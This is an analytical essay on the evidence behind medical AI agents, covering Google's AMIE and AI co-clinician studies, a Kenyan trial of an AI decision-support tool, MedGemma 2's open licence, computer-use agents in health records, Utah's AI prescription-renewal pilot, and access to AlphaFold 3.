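After 50 chats, the researchers switched AMIE's underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because a shortage of computing power had made the system slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality. But each model was used in only 50 chats, so the upper limit for each one separately is almost 6 per cent.

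The supervisors' smaller interventions are more informative, and Brodeur and colleagues describe three. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Six out of 98 is about 6 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 13 per cent.

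None of these interventions counted as a safety stop. But without a supervisor, the patient might have had to wait until the appointment for a correction, and the doctor might not have known that one was needed. Doctors returned surveys on 60 visits and reported that for 16 of these visits they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. Hospital staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the medical records, so connecting the two might reduce that number.

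The study hardly tested how AMIE handles emergencies, because the clinic had screened out patients with emergencies beforehand and no participant ended up in emergency care. A system that takes histories from anyone who asks would have to recognise emergencies, including a heart attack that the patient describes as indigestion.

### Diagnoses and treatment plans

Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors reviewed the patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed this diagnosis, or something very close to it, among its top seven suggestions for 88 of the 98 patients (90 per cent). It was among the first three for 73 patients and in first place for 55.

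For 52 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, with no diagnostic test to confirm it. Many of the doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before seeing the patient, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to judge its accuracy. It was somewhat more accurate for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test. This could be because AMIE influenced the diagnoses or because the cases were easier.

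The researchers also compared AMIE's plans with the doctors'. Three physicians rated each case without being told who had written which plan. There was no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

Unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record, and they also received AMIE's transcript. The study therefore compared AMIE's plans with those of doctors who had AMIE's help. AMIE, which had only the chat, may have proposed more tests because it had more possibilities to rule out.

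The blinding was also weaker than Brodeur and colleagues conclude from their figures. Raters guessed who had written the plans in 84 per cent of cases and were right in 59 per cent of all cases, so about 70 per cent of their guesses were correct, when chance would give 50 per cent. Raters who could often recognise the AI's plans might have marked them up or down.

The study had no control group of patients who saw a doctor without first talking to AMIE. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), who helped lead the work at Google, accept that it cannot support quantitative claims about AMIE's benefits. Doctors who had read the transcript called it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, and in 57 per cent of visits they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. These ratings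 do not show whether the changes were improvements.

Google announced the *Lancet* publication under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The March paper offers some support for this, since doctors said in interviews that they built rapport more quickly. But the doctors knew they were in a study of a new tool, and there were no ordinary visits for comparison. Patients had a better opinion of AI after using AMIE, yet fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential. They also rated its empathy lower than actors had in earlier studies. A tester programme can reveal such problems much sooner than another simulation can.

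### AI co-clinician: two agents in one system

AI co-clinician, the video system that Google DeepMind announced in April 2026, has to think carefully while talking without long pauses, so the company divided the work between two agents. The Talker speaks with the patient and watches and listens for signs such as laboured breathing. The Planner works in the background, keeping track of the symptoms, possible diagnoses and questions still to ask, and sends instructions to the Talker. For example, if a patient with back pain has not mentioned fever, the Planner can tell the Talker to ask about it.

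Shah and colleagues also tested a version without the Planner. It did worse in every area, and some of the people playing patients said it tended to finish quickly and leave most of the work to a doctor. But even with the Planner, the system invented examination findings.

Google first tested the system as a reference tool for doctors. Physicians prepared 98 realistic primary care questions, unrelated to the 98 patients in Boston. Karthikesalingam and colleagues report that 97 of the 98 answers contained no critical error, meaning wrong information or a vital omission. The true failure rate on questions of this kind could still be as high as about 5.5 per cent.

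In blind comparisons, physicians preferred AI co-clinician's answers to those of an existing clinical AI tool by 67 to 26, and to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search by 63 to 30, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. On multiple-choice questions about medicines, AI co-clinician only narrowly beat GPT-5.4, by 73.3 per cent to 72.7, while primary care doctors with reference books scored 61.3 per cent. On open-ended versions of the questions, AI co-clinician scored 95.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 90.9. A doctor outside Google's programme who only wants to look up a medicine may therefore lose little by using a public model.

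### The simulated video consultations

The video consultations were much harder for the system. Doctors at Harvard and Stanford wrote 20 scenarios in which the patient's appearance, voice or movements mattered. Ten junior doctors played the patients and consulted the full AI co-clinician, a version of it without the Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and three experienced primary care physicians. Only 30 of the 120 consultations were with the full AI co-clinician.

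The scores below are percentages of the available points on checklists written for each case.

| Area | AI co-clinician | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| **Triage** (deciding how urgently the patient needs care) | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| **Communication and counselling** | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| **Treatment steps** | 69.2 | 88.3 |
| **Red flags** (signs of a dangerous condition) | 66.7 | 86.7 |
| **Physical examination** | 51.5 | 73.2 |

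Shah and colleagues call the system "statistically non-inferior" in communication despite the gap of almost 17 points. A study with 30 consultations on each side can easily fail to detect a real difference, so this is weak evidence that the two were equal.

Google's announcement emphasises that AI co-clinician matched or exceeded the physicians in 68 of 140 areas. The researchers scored the same seven broad areas in each of the 20 scenarios, which gives the total of 140. The physicians did better in 72 of these comparisons, almost four times as many as the 19 in which the AI did better, and the two sides tied in 49. The announcement also states that the physicians performed better overall.

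Some of the errors could have been serious. AI co-clinician did not properly ask about self-harm in a case of depression. In another case, it told the patient to "follow my finger", although it has no fingers. Its successes included correcting one patient's inhaler technique and guiding another through a movement that revealed a shoulder injury.

More general ratings, such as whether the plan was sensible, made the system look better than the case checklists did. Shah and colleagues suggest that scales designed for human trainees may not suit AI. The human doctors spoke less fluently when they were less sure of the condition, but the system sounded just as professional when it left out important questions. A hospital that judges an agent by whether patients and staff liked it could therefore miss its most dangerous mistakes.

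The junior doctors who played the patients also graded the consultations. They did not know which AI system they were talking to, but they knew when they were talking to a physician, and this could have affected their grades. They could also follow examination instructions more precisely than most patients.

As of April, the partners evaluating AI co-clinician in six countries could not use it for diagnosis or treatment. This restriction fits the results, since the system missed a third of the points for red flags. It also means the partners cannot learn whether the system improves or worsens patients' health, because it does not affect their care.

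### A randomised trial in Kenya

The Penda Health trial measured patient outcomes. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, whose role is similar to that of nurse practitioners, see patients independently. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officers' notes during the visit and warn them of possible errors in diagnosis or treatment. The officers decided whether to act on a warning, and patients never saw the tool.

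An earlier study by OpenAI and Penda Health covered nearly 40,000 visits. Devex, a news site on global development, reported the study's main results as 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The study did not establish whether fewer errors led to healthier patients. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that PATH, a global health non-profit, had launched a separate trial in Nairobi with a planned 9,000 participants.

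Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe this trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. According to the medical education site ReachMD, the researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

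The results came out in summer 2026. Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of cases with AI and 2.0 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hospital admissions and deaths were similar in both groups, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Reviewers who did not know which group the officers were in found that those with AI wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose better treatments. Antibiotic-related costs were also lower with AI.

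The trial does not rule out an effect of AI Consult on health. If the two groups were about the same size, a rough calculation puts the effect between 4 fewer and 8 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The true range is wider, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. When only 2 per cent of treatments fail, even a useful tool's benefit is hard to detect. To detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent reliably, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 11,000 in each group, more than twice as many as Penda's trial had in total.

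Fourteen days of follow-up may also be too short. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise its significance. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. An infant sent home with such a defect might seem well two weeks later, so the trial's main outcome could miss such an error. One story cannot show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to follow some patients for longer.

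No serious adverse event was linked to the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged more than 90 per cent safe and appropriate. A trained officer can ignore the rest, but a patient using an agent alone may not recognise a bad warning.

Good plans and satisfied doctors are not enough to show that AMIE benefits patients. The Boston study measured diagnosis lists, plans and opinions. In Kenya, better decisions had no measurable effect on patients' health within two weeks.

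### The nationwide trial in virtual care

In February 2026, Google Research announced a randomised trial with Included Health, a large American healthcare provider, to test conversational AI in virtual care. The researchers planned to recruit consenting patients from across the country and compare care that involves the AI with standard clinical practice. When the trial was announced, it was still awaiting approval from an ethics board.

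This design solves several problems with the Boston study. Randomisation makes the groups similar on average, so the researchers can attribute a difference between them to the AI. Nationwide recruitment should bring in people who live far from a teaching hospital. And because the patients are already using virtual care, the AI would be compared with doctors who also cannot physically examine them.

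According to the announcement, the researchers will study the system's capabilities, limitations, helpfulness and safety. It does not specify the main outcome or the number of patients, which will largely determine what the trial can show. A few hundred patients may be enough if the main outcome is patient satisfaction, but the trial may need tens of thousands if it is missed emergencies or treatment failures.

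If a doctor watches every chat, the trial will provide little evidence about a service in which doctors only read summaries afterwards. The most useful trial would test the arrangement that Google and Included Health intend to offer.

### How the choice of partners affects the results

A developer that picks its own test sites will usually, and reasonably, pick capable ones. A teaching hospital has an ethics committee, researchers and doctors who can recognise a subtle error. The practice in Boston had 56 senior physicians and 110 residents, and it could have one of seven specialists watch each chat, which a rural clinic with one doctor could not do.

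The patients were selected too. They had to speak English as their main language, use the hospital's online portal and own a laptop or desktop computer, because supervision did not work on a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the practice's urgent visits during the study, but only 39 per cent of participants were 50 or older. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. A mistake about a medicine is also most likely to matter for these patients.

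These choices probably make an agent look safer than it would be elsewhere, but they can also make it look less useful. Shah and colleagues point out that their physicians came from two leading academic centres and knew they were being assessed, so they may have performed better than doctors usually do. An agent that performs worse than these physicians might still improve care where patients wait weeks for an appointment or cannot see a doctor at all. If Google tests only at strong hospitals, it may learn little about how its agents perform in the places where they could help most.

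Close supervision creates a similar difficulty, because the AI cannot save doctors' time overall while a doctor watches every chat from start to finish. It can save time once one doctor supervises many chats or reads them later, but more errors could then get through. The absence of safety stops in Boston is good evidence for a small reduction in supervision, such as having one doctor watch two chats at once, but poor evidence for removing the doctor.

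Unsupervised use can have different results. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that, in a large study of the public, chatbots gave inaccurate and inconsistent information to people seeking help with medical decisions. The study used older, general-purpose models, so its error rates may not apply to AMIE. But its participants used the chatbots without a physician ready to correct errors, as many people now do. Almost a quarter of the patients in Boston had used a chatbot for their own health before they met AMIE.

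Funding is a further source of bias. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the AMIE and AI co-clinician studies, and its employees helped to design them and analyse the results. The findings can still be true, and the Boston researchers registered their study in advance and reported AMIE's weaknesses, such as its impractical plans. The greater risk is that the developer chooses what to study and publish. If ten partners test a system and only the three with good results write papers, those papers may be honest but together give a misleading account of how well the system works. Google could reduce this risk by publishing a list of test sites at the start and reporting results from all of them, including those that withdraw.

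Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. Google has not released AI co-clinician's code or detailed instructions, partly because it worries that people would use the system in medicine without monitoring. The worry is reasonable, but withholding this material means that only Google's partners can produce the evidence that would settle it. Penda's tool ran on GPT-4o, a model that anyone could use, so researchers could study it without joining a tester programme. Google could get some of the same benefit by admitting a few evaluators whom it neither selects nor pays, provided they follow the same safety rules as its partners.

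### Who decides when testing ends

Google would answer many of these objections by saying that medicine tests everything in stages. A new drug also goes first to a small number of closely monitored people at selected hospitals, usually at the manufacturer's expense. The first study is not meant to prove that the drug works, and starting with frail patients in understaffed clinics would be reckless. On this view, the Boston study served its purpose, because the researchers began with ten patients and continued only after pausing to check that the supervision worked.

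This is a strong defence of the early stages. The Oxford Internet Institute, which led the study of the public, also compares such testing to clinical trials for new medicines, but calls for tests with diverse, real users. Testing that never goes beyond well-equipped partners would not meet that standard.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker because a drug stays the same from one trial to the next, whereas AMIE's underlying model changed halfway through a study of 100 chats. Testing would never catch up if every new model had to start again, but relying only on old results would mean using systems that nobody had tested. A sensible compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of simulated cases after each change and return to closely supervised chats with patients if the results differ.

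The other difference is that a drug company needs a regulator to agree that its trials are sufficient before it can start selling. Google describes phases for its agents, but does not state in its announcements what result would move an agent to the next phase or end the programme. Although some commercial health products and state pilots have reached patients by quicker routes, regulators may have a say before Google sells such an agent. Until then, Google decides how long a hospital outside the programme has to wait.

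Without a published target, critics can keep asking for one more study, and a company under commercial pressure can decide that the last one was enough. Google and its partners could set the target before the results of the nationwide trial come out. They might require, for example, that patients do no worse than under standard care by a stated margin, and that the upper confidence limit on the rate of serious uncorrected errors stay below a stated figure. If that figure were 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 chats with no such error, and more if they found even one. An ethics board or an independent panel of doctors and patients could choose the figures, since they have less at stake in when the system is released.

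## Medical agents that reach clinics and patients by other routes

A hospital outside Google's tester programmes can build a medical agent from an open model, or buy one from OpenAI or Google, without waiting for Google's trials. Utah has suspended some of its medical rules so that companies can try agents on patients. Many patients also use AI without waiting for a hospital to provide it. In OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), three in five American adults said they had used AI tools for their health or healthcare in the past three months.

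### An open model that developers can adapt

On 3 December 2026, Google released MedGemma 2, a model that developers can use to build clinical tools. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it for use on servers or offline devices. A developer still has to connect the model to patient records, decide what it may do and test the result.

MedGemma 2's main advance over the first version is that it can look things up. If a doctor asks about a patient's heart risk, it can query the hospital's record system, read the results and write code that calculates a clinical score. It can also cite medical papers or the hospital's own guidelines. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes two sizes. The larger has 25.2 billion parameters and suits a hospital server. A compressed version of the smaller one needs 4 to 5 gigabytes and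 runs on a phone without an internet connection.

Almost anyone can download the model after accepting Google's terms on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Google's *MedGemma model card* states that requests for the earlier version "are processed immediately", so nobody checks who the applicants are.

The published results come from benchmarks. The small model answers 82.3 per cent of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 69.1 per cent for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). On MedAgentBench, which tests whether an agent can use medical tools, the larger model scores 86.3 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for Gemma 4, the general-purpose model on which Google built it. The larger model therefore still fails about one task in seven, and a hospital switching from Gemma 4 would avoid only about a quarter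 of its failures.

Google has not published accuracy scores for the compressed phone version, and compressing a model can make it less accurate. A clinic with no internet connection is likely to use this version, and it may also have no specialist to catch a mistake.

InfoQ (2025) reported that in an early test of the first MedGemma, Vikas Gaur, a clinician, gave it a chest X-ray from a patient with confirmed tuberculosis, and the model interpreted it as normal. One image is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the model is now out of date. But a developer building a tool for a region with a lot of tuberculosis would need to test it on many such X-rays first.

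### What the licence leaves to the developer

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) put nearly all of this work and risk on the developer. Anyone who distributes the model or a tool based on it must seek a regulator's authorisation where the law requires it, and must pass Google's restrictions on to later users. Google provides the model "as is". If someone injured by the developer's use of the model makes a claim against Google, the developer must cover Google's costs.

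The terms also forbid any use that could lead a regulator to consider Google the "manufacturer" of a medical device. If Google reasonably decides this might happen, it can end the agreement, and the developer must then delete every copy of the model. A separate policy bans dangerous, illegal and malicious uses. Google would have trouble enforcing either the terms or the policy on a phone that never goes online.

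MedGemma's terms do not require developers to tell Google about errors or injuries, even if a tool built on the model misses a heart attack. Google could therefore release a third version without knowing how the second had failed in clinics. OpenAI, by contrast, requires its biology customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Still, open models reach places that tester programmes often miss. Jacaranda Health has adapted MedGemma for a text-message service for mothers in Tanzania. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi is adapting it for dermatology screening and outpatient triage. Google counts more than 10 million downloads of the MedGemma family since 2025 and over 1,000 models derived from it. A download may end up in a hospital or on a student's laptop, so these numbers show wide interest but don't measure how many patients the models affect.

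### Agents that operate health-record software

Hospitals that do not want to build their own agent can buy one. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes agents that click, type and move between applications as an employee would. For example, when a doctor recommends an MRI scan that the insurer must approve first, the agent finds the necessary information in the patient's record and enters it on the insurer's website, even if the two systems have no direct connection.

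OpenAI is developing these agents with the insurer Cigna Healthcare, the pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health, and Abridge and Ambience, which make software for clinical notes. Landi (2026) reported in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* that the work includes referrals and insurers' approvals. This resembles a tester programme, except that nobody else had to wait for the results, because OpenAI made the agents available to healthcare teams, developers and individual clinicians on the day it announced the partnerships, 16 November 2026. Eligible clinicians in the United States can use ChatGPT for Clinicians for free.

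The customer does most of the checking. It can decide which systems the agent may enter and which actions need a person's approval, and it can log what the agent does. These controls are useful, but a hospital has to set them up well and have someone read the logs.

OpenAI also tested the agents on simulated tasks from a doctor's electronic inbox. In one example, the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafted instructions on ibuprofen and cast care. It left the message unsent and the notes unsigned for a clinician to review. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) reports that reviewers rated 99 per cent of the work safe across 325 tasks, and that physicians rated it very or extremely helpful in 93 per cent of 646 assessments.

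If the safety figure counts whole tasks, about three of the 325 were unsafe. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 2.7 per cent. At 1 per cent, a clinic that gave the agent 1,000 such tasks a week would get about ten unsafe drafts. A clinician who reads every draft carefully should catch most of the unsafe ones, but it is hard to stay careful when 99 drafts out of 100 are fine. OpenAI also ran the models at their maximum reasoning effort, and a customer trying to save money might choose a lower setting.

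Independent evidence was scarce when OpenAI launched the agents. In June, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) called the reliability of such agents in medical software "largely unvalidated" and introduced MedCUA-Bench, a test with 18 clinical scenarios. They argue that tests should measure whether an agent finishes a task safely, not just whether it finishes. For example, an agent could write a perfect note but save it in the wrong patient's record.

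Companies were already using agents widely by then. In *Claude computer use in healthcare* (Locatelli, 2026), the automation company Asteroid reports running thousands of them in healthcare every week, eight times as many as six months earlier. Asteroid had early access to a computer-use tool from Anthropic, and its engineers used the months before the general release in August to make the tool work with healthcare systems. This is a sensible use of early access, but it doesn't measure what happens to patients.

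Google sells a similar product. In *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, Kurian (2026) describes an agent that an employee can give a goal. The agent plans the steps and works across the institution's medical records, insurance claims and administrative tools "with human oversight". Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, writes that clinicians spend nearly 28 hours a week reconciling information by hand. If that is right, even an agent that never gives medical advice could free a lot of clinicians' time for patients.

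The contract between the developer and the hospital will largely determine who pays when something goes wrong with either product. A clinician who signs an AI-written note also takes professional responsibility for it. Leaving drafts for clinicians to sign is good for safety, but it keeps that responsibility with them.

### Utah's exemption for prescription renewals

Utah goes further by letting an AI system make a decision that the law normally reserves for a licensed professional. Doctronic, a start-up, has offered automated prescription renewals there since January 2026. Patients confirm they live in Utah, choose from about 190 medicines, answer some questions and pay $4. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment or supply controlled drugs.

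The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy arranged this through a "regulatory mitigation" agreement, which suspends particular rules for one company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also take part, which here meant the state's licensing division. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, calls the pilot a significant departure from the usual state controls on medical practice.

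The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. Either side can end it at any time for any reason. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports on how many requests its system accepts and refuses, how often doctors agree with it, and any complaints or harm it learns about. It must also tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state.

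Doctors' supervision decreases in three stages, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article by Azra Bihorac:

1. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the system sends anything to a pharmacy.
2. They review the next 1,000 requests in the group afterwards.
3. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it.

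These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. If they found none in the next 1,000 either, the rate across all 1,250 could still be as high as about 0.24 per cent, or 24 in 10,000 renewals.

Before the pilot, Doctronic emphasised that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The company's chief executive co-authored the study behind this figure, which covered 500 online urgent-care visits. The study is weak evidence about renewals, because urgent-care doctors decide how to treat a new complaint, whereas a renewal requires noticing when an old treatment no longer suits the patient.

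### What the Utah data show

About three months into the pilot, a clinician still had to authorise every request. In a status report on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the state said it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its system's disagreements with clinicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers had found ways someone might manipulate the system, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

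More figures came out in October, when the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reports 97 per cent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. But two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they reviewed.

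The summary does not give the number of renewals the physicians reviewed, so it is hard to tell how worrying this is. They had safety concerns about roughly 2 per cent of renewals if they reviewed 600, or about 0.6 per cent if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. The 97 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because a disagreement could mean either that the AI was too cautious or that it renewed a dangerous prescription. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

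The totals also suggest that the AI has done very little work alone. A group of medicines has to go through 1,250 requests before the last stage, so two groups would need 2,500. With 2,317 requests in all, at most one group could have reached it by the end of September, unless the state shortened the stages. Almost all the evidence so far must therefore come from renewals that doctors checked before or after the system sent them.

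The absence of adverse events is only mildly reassuring. Doctronic has to report harm it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who falls ill three months after a renewal may not connect the two, or may tell only another doctor. The state could look for these cases by comparing how often people who used the service and similar patients who renewed in the ordinary way visit hospital.

Doctors' main objection is that the system lacks some clinical information. Some medicines on the list, including levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic quotes an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found no evidence in the public documents that the system can read laboratory results or doctors' notes. It can refer a case to a clinician only if the information it has gives a reason to. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a similar point about the blood-pressure medicine lisinopril,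 that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure but the AI cannot.

In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the state considered whether to require access to patients' health records, weighing the advantages against the limited information that clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions. This is a fair comparison. Doctronic argued in its application that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient, and someone who cannot get an appointment may run out of medicine. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. But if ordinary renewals are careless, that is also a reason to improve them, and software with access to the record could easily check for an overdue blood test.

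The state also started the pilot without consulting some of the people who knew most about the risks. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state acknowledged the next day, in the *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state had followed its own procedure, since the licensing division had approved the agreement, but discussing it with the board earlier might have raised the question about blood tests before launch.

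The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for running the system safely and preserves patients' right to seek compensation, and the company carries malpractice insurance. But its terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that the service creates a doctor-patient relationship, according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article. The licensing division promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. The state excused Doctronic from the usual duty to keep medical records and give them to patients, so an injured patient may have trouble proving what happened.

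Utah has since expanded the programme with pilots at three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). In October, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health signed agreements to test AI tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). Health systems could supply much of what the Doctronic pilot lacked, since they have patients' records and can see who later comes to hospital.

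### When an agent counts as a medical device

A state can suspend its own rules but not those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law both technically prohibit AI programs from handling prescriptions, but the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene in Utah. Doctronic's business therefore depends partly on the FDA not changing its position.

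Whether software counts as a device depends mostly on its intended use. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, software for a health facility's administrative work is not a device. Software that advises health professionals can also be exempt, but it must not analyse medical images or signals, and professionals must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

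An agent that files a request for an MRI scan is probably administrative. One that drafts a child's ibuprofen dose is closer to the boundary, and the exemption would depend on whether the doctor can see how it chose the dose. An agent that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption for professional advice, because no professional is involved. A developer who adapts MedGemma to diagnose tuberculosis from X-rays cannot use the exemption either. This helps to explain Google's clause about manufacturers, since the developer chooses the medical use and Google wants the developer to be the one who answers to the regulator.

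The American government is also paying to develop an agent for heart care and get it authorised by the FDA. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, runs the programme, called ADVOCATE. Public money could be especially useful here because a company has little reason to pay for a large trial if a rival can sell a similar product without one.

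Authorisation means that someone other than the developer decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Device makers must also report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, which Google's open-model terms do not require. Authorisation is slow for software that changes every few months, although the FDA can approve a plan for certain future changes in advance. Developers of an agent for heart patients would also need to decide who is responsible at night, when patients may get answers only from the agent.

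### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Evidence before ordinary use | Reach to under-served patients | Ability to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester programme** (AI co-clinician) | Slow; the developer sets the pace | Simulations, then supervised studies | Low at first, because partners need staff and equipment | High |
| **Open weights** (MedGemma 2) | Immediate | Benchmarks; the developer of each tool must do the rest | Potentially very high, including offline clinics | Very low |
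| **Commercial product** (ChatGPT for Healthcare, Gemini for healthcare) | Fast | Mainly the company's own tests | Depends on price, language and existing software | High |
| **State exemption** (Doctronic) | Fast within one state | Company study, then staged review during use | Fairly high in Utah, at $4 a renewal | High; the state can end it at any time |
| **FDA authorisation** (the aim of ADVOCATE) | Slow | Enough to satisfy a regulator | Depends on price and insurance | High; the regulator can act as well as the maker |

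A nurse in a village without internet can use MedGemma on her phone, but Google cannot withdraw it from the phone if it turns out to miss a common disease. A developer could reduce this problem by building an expiry date into each tool, so that the clinic has to connect every few months to download a new version.

Withdrawing a hosted agent can also do harm. If Utah ended the pilot, patients who relied on it would need another way to get their medicines, perhaps in a county with hardly any doctors. A hospital that had cut its administrative staff would have a similar problem if its agent stopped working.

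### Whether differences in risk explain the differences in access

Google uses three of these routes. It lets only selected institutions test AI co-clinician, sells Gemini for healthcare to organisations and lets almost anyone download MedGemma 2.

Risk explains some of this. AI co-clinician talks directly to patients, who may act on what it tells them, while Gemini for healthcare mostly moves information between systems under an employee's supervision. MedGemma 2 does nothing for a patient until somebody builds a tool with it. Utah's choice also makes sense in terms of risk, since renewing a doctor's prescription is usually safer than diagnosing a new illness.

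But the differences look less reasonable from the patient's side. A developer could use MedGemma 2 to build an agent that asks about symptoms and decides how urgently someone needs care, which is part of what AI co-clinician does. If either agent failed to recognise a heart attack, the patient would be in the same danger. Google's partners had to agree not to use AI co-clinician for diagnosis or treatment while they studied it. The developer using MedGemma 2 would have to follow local law, but Google would not require it to run any supervised consultations.

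Responsibility for harm seems to explain the pattern better. Google made the whole AI co-clinician system and chose the hospital, so it would have to answer if the system harmed a patient, whereas the MedGemma licence puts the blame and the cost on somebody else if a tool built with the model does. Google may well have other motives, such as helping clinics that could never afford a commercial product, and open release does help them. But Google is at least partly managing its own risk by restricting AI co-clinician and releasing MedGemma.

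Google could narrow the gap without restricting access to MedGemma. It could require anyone who offers patients a tool based on the model to publish local test results and report serious errors, while leaving researchers free to experiment. Some developers would ignore the rule, and a small charity might need help with the testing. Utah already asks for monthly reports from a start-up that charges $4 per prescription renewal.

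## Scientific tools that were restricted first and opened later

Google also tightly limited access to two of its systems for scientists, AlphaFold 3 and AI co-scientist, at first, and later opened them to many more people. Histories like these can show how a restriction ended and who pushed to end it, but not what would have happened if Google had opened the tool from the first day or never opened it.

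### AlphaFold 3: a paper without code

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape of a protein together with the molecules attached to it, such as DNA, RNA or a possible drug. Many drugs work by binding to a protein, so drug developers want to know how the two fit together. Google DeepMind built the model with Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery. They described it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, published in *Nature* on 8 May 2024.

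Scientists had been able to download the code of AlphaFold 2, but for AlphaFold 3 they got only pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a programmer still has to turn into working software. They could use the model only through AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial work that allowed 10 predictions a day at first and later 20. The server accepted small molecules only from a fixed list, so a chemist could not enter a newly designed drug.

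These limits hardly mattered to a cell biologist checking one pair of proteins, but comparing 5,000 pairs would have taken 500 days at the original rate. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) pointed out that a dozen students with their own logins could run about 7,000 predictions a month at the higher limit. That suggests the quota was a weak barrier, but extra logins would not have helped the chemist.

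In an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, ten scientists including Wankowicz and Beltrao complained that nobody could test the AlphaFold 3 paper's main claims, especially the one about new drug-like molecules, and that turning the pseudocode into software would take months. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The scientists accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company getting the prestige of a peer-reviewed paper for results that others could not reproduce.

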